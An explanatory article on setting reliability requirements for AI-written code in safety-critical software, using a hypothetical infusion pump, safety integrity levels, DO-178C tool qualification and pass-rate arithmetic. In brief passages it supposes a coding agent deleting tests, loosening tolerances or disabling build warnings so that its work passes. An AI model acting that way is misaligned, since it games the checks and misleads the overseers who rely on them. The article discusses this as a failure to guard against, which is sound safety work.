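# Reliability requirements for AI-written code in safety-relevant software

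## What does a reliability requirement for AI-written code measure?

A reliability requirement for software is a limit on how often the software may fail. Engineers usually write it as a number, such as a maximum number of failures per hour, based on the harm a failure can do. It matters most for safety-relevant software, whose failure can contribute to injury, death, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. Most such requirements date from a time when people wrote the code. At some companies AI now writes most of the code, and AI agents do a growing share of the work. An agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a task that a person has set. An autonomous change is a code change that an agent writes and submits without a person steering each step.

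The best-known figures on the spread of AI-written code come from two companies reporting on themselves. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure for 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). By October Pichai had dropped the measure, calling it "meaningless" because AI by then influenced every part of the code that Google touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 to Claude in its filing for a stock-market listing. The filing also says that the daily volume of code per engineer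 is more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", does not disclose how much of the code ships without human edits, and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

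These shares cover all kinds of company code and don't measure its quality. Volume still matters, because if released code had as many faults per thousand lines as before, 45 times as much code per engineer would mean 45 times as many released faults per engineer.

### A change to an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its software turns the nurse's entries into a motor speed, and it stops the motor and sounds an alarm when a sensor detects air in the line. Suppose that a manufacturer gives an AI agent the job of maintaining this software. (The example is hypothetical, and so are its numbers.)

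A hospital asks for a new feature. Until now its nurses have entered a flow in millilitres per hour. They would like to enter the dose as doctors prescribe it, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and leave the conversion to the pump:

flow (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg/mL)

For a dose of 5 µg/kg/min, a patient of 70 kg and a solution of 1,600 µg/mL, the answer is 13.1 mL/h.

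An engineer writes the request down as a task. The agent searches the repository (the source code and its history) for the files that handle dosing, edits them, adds tests and corrects its work until the tests pass. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main code. A server builds the software and runs the full test suite. A reviewer, who may be a person, another AI system or both in turn, compares the old code with the new and asks for corrections. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main code. Later the manufacturer gathers the merged changes into a release, carries out its final verification and installs the release on pumps in hospitals, which is the first point at which the change can hurt a patient.

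Anthropic has described how the team behind Claude Code, its coding agent, reviews a codebase of which Claude writes roughly 90%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request going through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predates the change. Both details make correct changes hard to count. The fifty versions could count as fifty attempts or as one, and a fault in old code that a new feature exposes could count against the agent or against whoever wrote the old code.

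### Correct changes, escaped faults and failures in use

The simplest measure to require is how often the agent produces a correct change. Nobody can observe correctness directly, so people measure a pass rate, which is the share of attempted changes that meet a stated check, such as a test suite or a reviewer's approval. The pass rate depends on the agent, the kind of task and the check. An agent that keeps working until the tests pass will have a pass rate near 100% on those tests, but its code may still contain faults that they cannot detect.

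The manufacturer has more reason to care about the escape rate, which is the share of all changes that are faulty and still pass every check into release. If an agent gets 950 of 1,000 changes to the pump right, and tests and reviewers stop 45 of the 50 faulty ones, five faulty changes escape, a rate of 0.5%. A weaker agent that gets only 900 right has the same escape rate if the checks stop 95 of its 100 faulty changes. Calculating the escape rate from the share of correct changes therefore also requires knowing what proportion of that agent's faulty changes these particular checks catch.

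The risk to patients depends on how often the running pump does the wrong thing, which the number of escaped changes doesn't determine. The five escaped changes might never harm anyone, or they might disable every pump on the first morning. This is because a fault is a defect in the code, and it causes a failure, meaning wrong behaviour, only when certain inputs reach it.

Suppose first that the agent left out the factor of 60 in the dose formula. The pump then delivers 0.22 mL/h instead of the 13.1 mL/h the patient needs in every infusion that uses the new feature, so it fails the first time a nurse uses the feature.

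Now suppose the formula is right but the agent's code rounds the patient's weight to the nearest kilogram. A 70.4 kg patient gets a dose about half a percent too low, which is well within the error a pump is allowed. A 600-gram premature infant gets the dose for a whole kilogram, which is two thirds too much. The same release can run on an adult ward for the life of the pump without this rounding causing a failure, but it will fail in a neonatal unit with the first small infant whose dose the nurses enter by weight.

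The two wards differ in their operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that software meets in real use. For a given release, the chance of failure on one infusion is the total probability, under that profile, of the inputs that trigger a fault. If one infusion in 200 goes to an infant whose weight the software rounds incorrectly, that chance is 1 in 200. In a hospital without such infants, the same code has a zero chance of failure. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Bev Littlewood (1996) attributed the uncertainty about when a program will fail to our not knowing which inputs would make it fail and which inputs it will receive.

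He also noted that someone who removes a fault does not know its "size", meaning how much the reliability improves once the fault is gone, and that attempted repairs often introduce new faults. A maintenance agent could repair twenty faults a week and barely change the failure rate if all twenty lay on paths that hospitals hardly use. A clean record in use does not give an escape rate either, because we would expect a year without incidents on adult wards whether or not the rounding fault is there.

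### Failures per hour and failures on demand

The pump delivers its drug continuously, so the natural measure for that function is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The pump rarely has to stop its motor because air has entered the line, but that function has to work when it is needed. Engineers therefore state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

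Converting one measure to the other requires knowing how often demands occur. Suppose air enters a line once in 1,000 hours of pumping and the stop function fails on one demand in 1,000. Air then gets past the pump once in a million hours. In a fleet of 10,000 pumps, each running 4,000 hours a year, this would happen 40 times a year. If air entered only once in 100,000 hours, it would happen about once every two and a half years with the same software.

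Littlewood gives a real example of each kind. Flight-critical electronics in civil aircraft, such as the fly-by-wire controls of the Airbus A320, had to have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England originally had to have a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. After people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, a fresh analysis of the whole reactor's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough. The aircraft and reactor figures can't be compared directly, because one is per hour and the other per demand, and demands on a reactor's protection system are rare.

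Numbers of this form come from hardware engineering and fit software awkwardly. Nobody can predict when a particular pump motor will wear out or break, but the average over many motors is fairly stable. This is a random hardware fault, and a second motor is a good defence against it. A wrong dose formula is a systematic fault, which arises in specification, design or coding and is present in every copy of the software. Two processors running the same formula will compute the same wrong flow at the same time. In Littlewood's account, software is pure design, so its unreliability always comes from design faults, which he attributed to human intellectual failure. The reliability theory developed for breaking components therefore does not apply to it. When an agent writes the formula, the fault has a different origin, but it is still systematic and a spare processor does not protect against it.

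A program that fails every time it receives a certain input still has a probability of failure, which depends on how often that input occurs in the operational profile. The presence of the rounding fault is not a matter of chance, but the arrival of a 600-gram infant is, so the failure is a chance event from the ward's point of view. Because software fails through design faults rather than wear, safety standards assign it grades of rigour, such as the safety integrity level (SIL) and the design assurance level (DAL).

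### What a reliability claim has to contain

"The agent is 97% reliable" is too vague to be true or false. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the conditions under which it applies (the "operational envelope") and is backed by documented evidence. They are writing about AI systems in operation, such as chatbots and self-driving cars. The same requirements apply to AI-written code, but the agent and the pump software each need a separate claim.

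For the pump, failure might mean a flow more than 5% away from the prescribed dose, or air in the line that does not stop the pump. A careless definition can leave out what matters most. Littlewood mentions an American air traffic control system that had to be out of service for less than three seconds a year, and he found it curious that there seemed to be no requirement on safety-related events. A system could meet that target and still show a controller the wrong position of an aircraft. For the agent, the definition has to cover conduct as well as results, since Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools as failures. By that standard, an agent that delivers a correct dose formula but deletes an inconvenient test has failed, although its work would count as a success in a plain pass rate.

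The conditions for the pump include the wards where it is used, the drugs it delivers and the habits of the nurses who operate it. For the agent, they include the kind of task, the repository, the instructions and the tools. Evidence holds only while these conditions stay materially the same, and Pan and colleagues want engineers to document any change of model, prompt or tool and retest what it affects. A maintenance agent, however, changes the pump software with every merge, so field records from the last release are only partly relevant to the next. The agent also changes whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model, and a pass rate from the old model is then weak evidence about the new one.

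A failure count also has to be divided by the amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with road tests of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019, in which four companies reported 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The companies rank differently by raw count than by disengagements per mile. For a pump, the denominator would be hours or infusions, and for an agent, attempted changes. A rate alone also doesn't account for severity. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and for this reason they call mean task success the least informative form of reliability evidence. For example, two agents may both get 97 changes in 100 right, but one misplaces labels on the screen in the other three while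 the other miscalculates doses.

Google's newest figures on its own code leave several questions open. Pichai said that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, engineers submitted 30% more changes, while rollbacks (reversals of submitted changes) fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* describes Argon as an internal coding agent, while Hindustan Times describes it as the Gemini 4 model. As Mint points out, the figures do not isolate the effect of AI. Pichai also did not specify whether the number of rollbacks fell by a third or their share of all changes did. If it was the number, rollbacks per change fell by almost half; if it was the share, the number fell by only about 13%. Four weeks is also a short time for faults on rarely executed paths to appear, and the latest changes had only days. The drop is encouraging, but engineers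 roll back a change only after someone has noticed a problem. To calculate an escape rate, Google would also have to know how many faulty changes are still running undetected.

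## What do safety standards require of software, and of a tool that writes it?

Safety standards set a reliability target based on the harm a failure could cause. For software, they then prescribe how engineers must develop and check it. The most general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems in all industries. The rail, chemical, machinery and car industries have each adapted it. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010.

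### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Consider a vessel in a chemical plant. About once a year its cooling fails and the pressure rises to a dangerous level. A protection system measures the pressure and shuts the feed valve before the vessel bursts. (The plant is as hypothetical as the infusion pump.)

The engineers start from the hazard, a burst vessel, and judge how severe its consequences would be. IEC 61508 offers an example scheme with four categories of consequence, from minor injuries to multiple deaths, and six of likelihood, from "frequent" to "incredible". Each combination falls into one of four risk classes. A hazard that would kill one person is unacceptable in any circumstances if it is "probable". If it is "remote", the risk is tolerable once further reduction would cost more than it is worth.

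They then need a figure for how often the accident may happen. IEC 61508 does not supply one, so the operator has to choose a figure and defend it. Suppose that the operator tolerates one burst in 5,000 years. Without the protection system the vessel would burst once a year, so the system has to make bursts 5,000 times rarer. This is the required risk reduction, and it fixes how often the system may fail when the pressure rises:

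tolerable probability of failure on demand = tolerated accidents per year ÷ demands per year = (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 1 = 0.0002

The result, 2 failures in 10,000 demands, falls in the band for SIL 3.

| SIL | Up to one demand a year: probability of a dangerous failure on demand | More frequent demands or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
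| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Only dangerous failures count. If the system shuts the valve when nothing is wrong, the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt.

To reach a given SIL, a function must keep its probability of dangerous failure below the upper limit of that SIL's band. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too strict. That figure is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band. The draft software part of the standard's next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest targets for any single system, because relatively complex systems cannot at present do better.

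Using the wrong column can give the wrong SIL. At one demand a year the two columns agree, since 0.0002 failures a year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is also SIL 3. If the cooling failed ten times a year and the operator still tolerated only one burst in 5,000 years, the system could fail on no more than 2 demands in 100,000, which is SIL 4 in the per-demand column. But the hourly column applies at ten demands a year, and the function stays at SIL 3 because the hourly figure has not changed.

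Other safeguards can lower the SIL that the electronic system needs. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that opens nine times out of ten, the electronic system needs to make bursts only 500 times rarer, and SIL 2 is enough. This holds only if the valve and the electronics do not tend to fail together. The target at Sizewell B was also relaxed by one level, from SIL 4 to SIL 3.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so "SIL 3 software" is a loose expression. The sensor, processor, software and valve must together stay within the 0.0002 limit. IEC's draft uses a separate grade for design and development, called systematic capability, which is a measure of confidence that engineers have avoided or controlled systematic faults.

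The hourly limits also apply to each device separately. Makers of infusion pumps do not use SILs, but the same arithmetic works for their pumps. The fleet of 10,000 pumps described earlier runs for 40 million hours a year, so a function at the upper limit of SIL 3 would fail dangerously four times a year across the fleet. A manufacturer that finds this intolerable has to set a stricter target for each pump.

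### Aircraft software and its five levels

Aviation rules also require worse failures to be rarer. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For large aircraft, US rules require such conditions to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as less than one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

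The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from accident records. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which allows 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from all systems together. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe.

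Software gets its design assurance level from the worst failure condition it can contribute to. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, approve airborne software against DO-178C, which lists objectives for each level, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives (of these, with independence) | Structural coverage |
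|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 (30) | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board, or a crew barely able to cope | 10⁻⁷ | 69 (18) | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or higher workload | 10⁻⁵ | 62 (5) | Statements |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra workload | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 (2) | None |
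| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | None |

"With independence" means that someone other than the author must do the checking. DO-178C dates from 2011 and assumes a human author, so it has no rule on whether a second run of the same AI model counts as independent of the first.

Structural coverage is the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. Suppose a pump must stop its motor if there is air in the line or its door is open, but an agent has written "and" instead of "or". Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line. One test, with air in the line and the door open, does this, and the pump correctly stops. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the pump does not stop. With no air in the line and the door closed, the pump correctly keeps running, so both tests pass without revealing the fault.

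Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The tests must therefore include a case with air in the line and the door closed, which the faulty pump fails because it keeps running.

Code can have full test coverage and still contain faults. For example, if a dosing program rounds the patient's weight, one test with a 70 kg patient executes the rounding line, so the line counts as covered, but a 600-gram infant will still get the wrong dose. DO-178C therefore requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements, including tests of abnormal inputs, and to use coverage to find what those tests missed.

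### Why software gets a process instead of a measured failure rate

Both schemes start from a numerical failure target, but neither requires anyone to measure whether software meets it. By the late 1970s, engineers who certified aircraft had found that the statistical methods they used for hardware could not predict how often development errors would make software fail. Nor can a manufacturer demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by running the software, because the test would last longer than any project.

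The two schemes differ in what a company may claim once it has followed them. IEC's draft says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a company to treat the target for a safety function as achieved if it has met all the requirements of the standard. DO-178C is stricter. A software level does not give the software a failure rate, and safety analysts may not use a rate based on that level in their calculations the way they use a hardware component's failure rate.

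Critics of SILs have pointed out that the IEC claim can become circular when a system is rated SIL 3 because its makers followed the process for SIL 3 systems. The criticism is fair with respect to the failure probability. Meeting every requirement is good evidence of care and makes many kinds of fault less likely, but it does not show whether that probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. The IEC draft itself says that its requirements against systematic faults are based on industry experience and judgement.

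That experience comes from teams of people, so it is harder to apply to AI-written code. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that should emerge from the more than 200 contributing requirements in IEC 61508. They include correctness, simplicity, predictability, freedom from common-cause faults and the ability to be safely modified. The article leaves open whether AI-generated software can have these properties.

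An assessor can look for most of these properties in the finished code and its documents, whoever wrote them. Inferring a low failure rate from a good process is less certain. Traceability, for example, means documenting the links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An engineer who draws up these links by hand has to think about each requirement again and may notice that one is missing or wrong. An agent can produce a complete set in minutes without anyone thinking about the requirements. Its documents would look the same to an assessor but would be weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

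### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The grade depends on how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in situations where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others could control the hazard. A seat motor that starts by itself is a nuisance in a parked car, but on a motorway it can push the driver away from the pedals. The standard sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. For software, it prescribes design and verification methods that are stricter for higher grades.

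IEC 62304 covers medical software, including infusion pump software. It has three safety classes: A if no injury is possible, B if injury is possible but not serious, and C if death or serious injury is possible. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. A record of very few failures therefore cannot lower the class, but a safeguard outside the software can. The pump's dose calculation belongs in class C because a wrong flow can kill. A lower class might be justified if a separate mechanical limiter kept the flow within safe bounds whatever the software did.

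The pump's dosing code therefore stays in class C, and the manufacturer needs the full set of design and verification records for that class, whether the agent gets 90% or 99.9% of its changes right.

### When a tool needs qualification

Safety standards regulate the tools used to develop software as well as the software itself, because a faulty tool can put a fault into the software or hide one. Tool qualification is the evidence an engineer needs before trusting a tool's output without fully checking it.

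Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard would otherwise require. A compiler could insert a fault into flight software, but it usually doesn't need qualification because engineers test the compiled program.

If a tool needs qualification, a companion document, DO-330, specifies the work in five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool that could insert a fault needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. For a tool that could only fail to detect a fault, TQL-5 is normally enough, but level A and B software requires TQL-4 if engineers also use the tool's results to justify dropping other checks. TQL-1 work is about as demanding as developing level A flight software, and includes setting requirements for the tool, controlling its design and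 testing each function.

A language model is a poor candidate for this because its developers train it without writing down a design from which an assessor could trace each behaviour to a requirement. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes this obstacle for neural networks inside aircraft systems, whose weights engineers cannot trace back to higher-level requirements. The same problem applies to a network that writes the software.

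Qualification also applies to a fixed version of a tool in a fixed setup. A supplier may replace the model behind a coding agent several times during one aircraft programme, and each replacement would require the evidence to be reassessed. Even a fixed model can write different code when given the same task twice, so passing a qualification test does not establish what the next run will produce. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which produce the same output from the same input in the same environment.

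Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and that agents built on language models vary from run to run. A tool that varies can still produce deterministic software. An agent may write two different versions of an air alarm on two days, but the version that the manufacturer releases can behave the same way every time it runs. Engineers can verify that version without knowing what else the agent might have written.

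Full verification of the output can therefore remove the need for qualification. Human programmers do not produce the same code twice either, and no standard requires them to be qualified as tools. If a company treats an agent's code like a programmer's and meets every verification objective for the level, it has not relied on the agent for anything that needs qualification.

The exemption seldom covers everything an agent does, because agents seldom only write code. The agent that maintains the infusion pump's software also writes tests, and another AI system may review the result. Under the aviation rules, people would have to review those tests against the requirements, and an AI reviewer could not replace a required review unless someone qualified it as a verification tool. A company that follows this route avoids writing the code but still has to verify it, and that work grows with the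 agent's output. Conventional tools such as coverage analysers can do some of the verification, and makers can qualify them because they do a limited, well-specified job.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 makes the same trade-off explicit by assigning a tool confidence level (TCL) based on the damage the tool could do and the chance that later steps will prevent or detect it.

| Could a malfunction of the tool introduce a fault or fail to detect one? | Confidence that other steps prevent or detect the error | Tool confidence level |
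|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A coding agent can introduce faults, so its level depends on confidence that the tests and reviews that follow will catch them. ISO 26262 does not define "high" confidence as a percentage. A company could hardly claim high confidence for a dosing function if its checks let one faulty change in ten through, as in the earlier example. Another company could reach TCL1 with the same agent if its checks were better.

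Unlike a compiler, an agent that can edit the whole repository could delete a test, loosen a tolerance or switch off a warning in the build settings, which would weaken the checks its confidence level depends on. To justify TCL1, a company would have to prevent the agent from editing the safety tests and build settings, or have a person approve every change to them.

For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, the standard accepts qualification evidence such as a record of earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, and validation tests. A record of use counts only if the tool and its use have stayed much the same, so most of it would no longer count after a change to a new model.

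Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering in a related way, by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how easily people can observe that output. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without appropriate safeguards. Under this scheme, an autonomous change to the dosing code rates high on autonomy and impact, but has the advantage that anyone can read and test the result.

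### Generators that translate models into code

Engineers were using tools to generate safety-relevant code long before language models could write it. In many car and aircraft projects, they draw a control system as a diagram in a modelling language such as Simulink or SCADE, simulate it, and use a generator to translate it into C. MISRA (2025), a consortium of companies and academics that publishes guidelines for embedded software, compares this translation to what a compiler does. Some generators come with full qualification evidence. SCADE's, for example, is available with a DO-330 qualification kit for TQL-1, so engineers can verify the model and skip part of the checking of the generated code.

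These generators can meet such requirements because their task is precisely defined. The model itself defines how the code should behave, and engineers can simulate it. ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the model and the code on the same test cases and compare the results. The generator also uses a limited set of translation rules, so its maker can document the results in advance. MathWorks' *Developing a MISRA C Standard Compliance Statement* has tables showing, rule by rule, how code from the company's Embedded Coder complies with MISRA C. No one could draw up such a table for a language model, because its output does not come from a fixed set of rules.

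MISRA still advises that similar criteria can apply to generated and handwritten code. A generator can produce code with undefined behaviour because of a feature in the model, a configuration setting or an error in the generator.

An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "let nurses enter the dose by weight", which cannot be simulated to provide a reference for checking the code. The pump's manufacturer could supply that reference by writing the dose formula as a small executable model and comparing its results with those of the agent's code. For a 600-gram infant, with the dose and solution used earlier, the model gives 0.11 mL/h, while code that rounds the weight up to 1 kg gives 0.19 mL/h. The comparison would expose the fault, provided the test cases included a patient that small. For new functions, people would still have to write and check the model, which moves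 much of the work from the code to the specification.

### What regulators and standards bodies say about AI-written code

The FAA's roadmap deals mainly with machine-learning models that run aboard aircraft, but it also covers AI used as a development aid. It says that the agency's existing regulations and guidance were not written with AI in mind but are general enough to apply to it. Companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, regardless of how they created the code and documents. AI-written flight software must therefore meet the same objectives as any other flight software.

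The roadmap says that language models trained on industry standards might develop software, test it and trace requirements with more assurance than people do by hand, since human error already affects these activities. It also warns that the models may invent material or fail to comply with some criteria, and it makes the question a high priority for research. The FAA planned to draft two policies by the end of 2024, one asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early and the other listing considerations for AI used in developing airborne systems. A company cannot rely on these plans as rules. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) was in force for a year, until March 2026, but it governed only the agency's own employees and contractors.

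EASA also approves airborne software under DO-178C, so the objectives and the tool qualification rules are the same in Europe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304 for medical software. It is still unclear whether either agency has added anything specific to AI-written code.

The MISRA consortium's January 2025 introduction to automatic code generation covers only translators from models to code and does not mention generative AI. The 2025 edition of MISRA C, the consortium's widely used rules for the C language, apparently does. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, says that the edition addresses AI-generated code, and his employer, the test-tool maker Parasoft, advertises a session on the "clarification" it contains. These vendor descriptions are enough to show that MISRA C now addresses such code, but not to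 establish what it requires.

The same edition moved the guidelines for automatically generated code into a separate document, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*. Jill Britton of the tool maker Perforce explained in the article that nobody reads or modifies such code, so rules against confusing the letter l with the digit 1, for example, do not apply to it. People do review an agent's changes, and the next agent or engineer edits them, so this reason for relaxing the readability rules does not apply to code written by agents.

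In IEC's February 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, the only AI requirements are references in the scope to outside guidance. But the draft also applies to software "used to develop a safety-related system", which includes coding agents. An agent would therefore come under the general rules for support tools, to which the draft adds a mandatory annex on confidence in development tools. The annex classifies a tool in the context of its use and covers its configuration, documentation and evidence from its usage history. A frequently replaced model does worst on these points. A company that keeps to one model version, records the model's errors and restricts its access would be better placed to meet the annex's requirements.

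The outside guidance is still incomplete. One part of it, the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also covers AI used to develop safety-related functions. The scope that the British standards body BSI published for another part of the draft allows one class of AI software only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The comment period on the third part of that specification, which gives application examples, did not close until 10 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*.

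The new edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. The Albanian standards body, DPS, lists the final text of the software part as registered on 1 June 2026 (*IEC 61508-3 ED3*), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, a company whose agent writes code for a SIL 3 function has to work with the 2010 edition. Its examples of support tools include language translators, testing and debugging tools, and configuration management tools (IEC, 2010), and a coding agent can do some of the work of each.

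## How is a required pass rate derived from the harm a bad change can do?

Safety standards specify how a manufacturer must develop and check dosing code, but not how many of an agent's changes must be correct. The manufacturer can derive that figure by deciding how many faulty changes it can accept in released code, then working back through its checks to find how many the agent can submit.

### From changes to faulty releases

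Four quantities determine how many faulty changes reach users:

faulty releases = number of changes × share faulty × share of faulty changes that tests miss × share of those that review also misses

In the earlier example, the infusion pump's agent got 50 of 1,000 changes wrong and five of them escaped. Suppose it submits those 1,000 changes every month, tests catch 80% of the faulty ones, and reviewers catch half of the remaining ten:

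1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 faulty releases a month

If the manufacturer wants no more than one faulty release a year, it can improve the agent or the checks. The present checks together miss one faulty change in ten, so the agent could make at most ten faulty changes among the 12,000 it submits in a year, and about 99.92% of its changes would have to be correct. If the agent stays as it is, it will make 600 faulty changes a year, and the checks must catch all but one of them.

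If faulty releases occur independently and average one a year, 63% of years will have at least one. With the same checks, an agent would need to get 99.99% of its changes right to have a 90% chance of a year without a faulty release.

The calculation also assumes that tests and reviewers miss faults independently. Reviewers who catch half of all faulty changes in a trial may catch a smaller share of those that pass the tests, because these may be subtler. If they caught only 20% of them, eight faulty changes a month would escape. The danger is greater when the same model writes the tests and reviews the code, because copies of a model often fail together, as Pan and colleagues note.

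The agent's pass rate on the tests is 96% here, not 95%, because ten faulty changes get through along with the 950 correct ones.

### What happens when agents submit more changes

If the pump's agent submitted 10,000 changes a month and the limit stayed at one faulty release a year, 99.992% of its changes would have to be correct. For a fixed limit, the tolerable share of faulty changes is inversely proportional to the number of changes submitted.

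*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The rise in changes alone would cut the tolerable share of faulty changes by a third. The changes that people submitted also doubled in length. If faults per line stayed the same, the two trends together would triple the number of faults.

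A higher volume of changes can also weaken the checks. At Meta, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell over the same period. Suppose the pump's agent becomes ten times as productive but the manufacturer keeps the same reviewers. If hurrying makes them miss 90% of the faults that reach them instead of 50%, the manufacturer would release 90 faulty changes a month, 18 times as many as before.

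### Weighting faults by the harm they do

The formula counts a misplaced label and a lethal dose as one faulty release each. To allow for severity, the manufacturer can give each kind of fault a weight and multiply it by how often that kind escapes. Here is how the 60 faulty releases a year might divide, with invented weights:

| Effect of the fault | Faulty releases a year | Weight | Weighted harm a year |
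|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced label | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Delayed treatment | 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| Lethal dose | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The lethal fault escapes only once in ten years but accounts for 87% of the harm. The average harm per faulty release is about 19, but in a typical year no such fault escapes, and the manufacturer would record an average of 2.5. If it judged the agent by that year, it would underestimate the harm almost eightfold.

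The result also depends heavily on the weights. Rabanser and colleagues propose a safety score for agents, calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracting the product from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the worst kind has 1. An agent that does the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues exclude this score from their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare catastrophes, and they treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

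Setting a separate limit for each kind of fault is safer than limiting a weighted total, because a fall in minor faults can't offset a rise in lethal ones. The manufacturer also doesn't have to decide how many misplaced labels are as bad as a death.

### Setting the limit from an absolute risk target

The manufacturer still has to choose each limit. It can start from a tolerable number of injuries, much as engineers start from a tolerable accident rate when they assign a SIL.

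Suppose 20 of the 1,000 monthly changes affect dosing. The manufacturer tolerates one serious injury in 100 years from faults in these changes, and it estimates that a released dosing fault has a 50% chance of injuring someone before anyone finds it.

tolerable faulty releases a year = tolerated injuries a year ÷ injuries per faulty release = 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02

The agent makes 240 dosing changes a year and the checks miss one faulty change in ten, so 99.92% of its dosing changes must be correct to keep faulty dosing releases to one every 50 years. A limit of one faulty release of any kind a year requires the same pass rate, because it is 50 times looser but covers 50 times as many changes. The other 980 changes a month could stay at 95%, provided that they can't affect the dose and the manufacturer accepts about 59 less serious faulty releases a year.

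This method bases the requirement directly on injuries, and the requirement tightens as volume grows. Its weak point is the assumed one-in-two chance of injury, which nobody can measure in advance. If the true chance is one in 20, getting 99.2% of dosing changes right would be enough.

An absolute target also gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the target, even if further improvement would cost almost nothing.

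### As low as reasonably practicable

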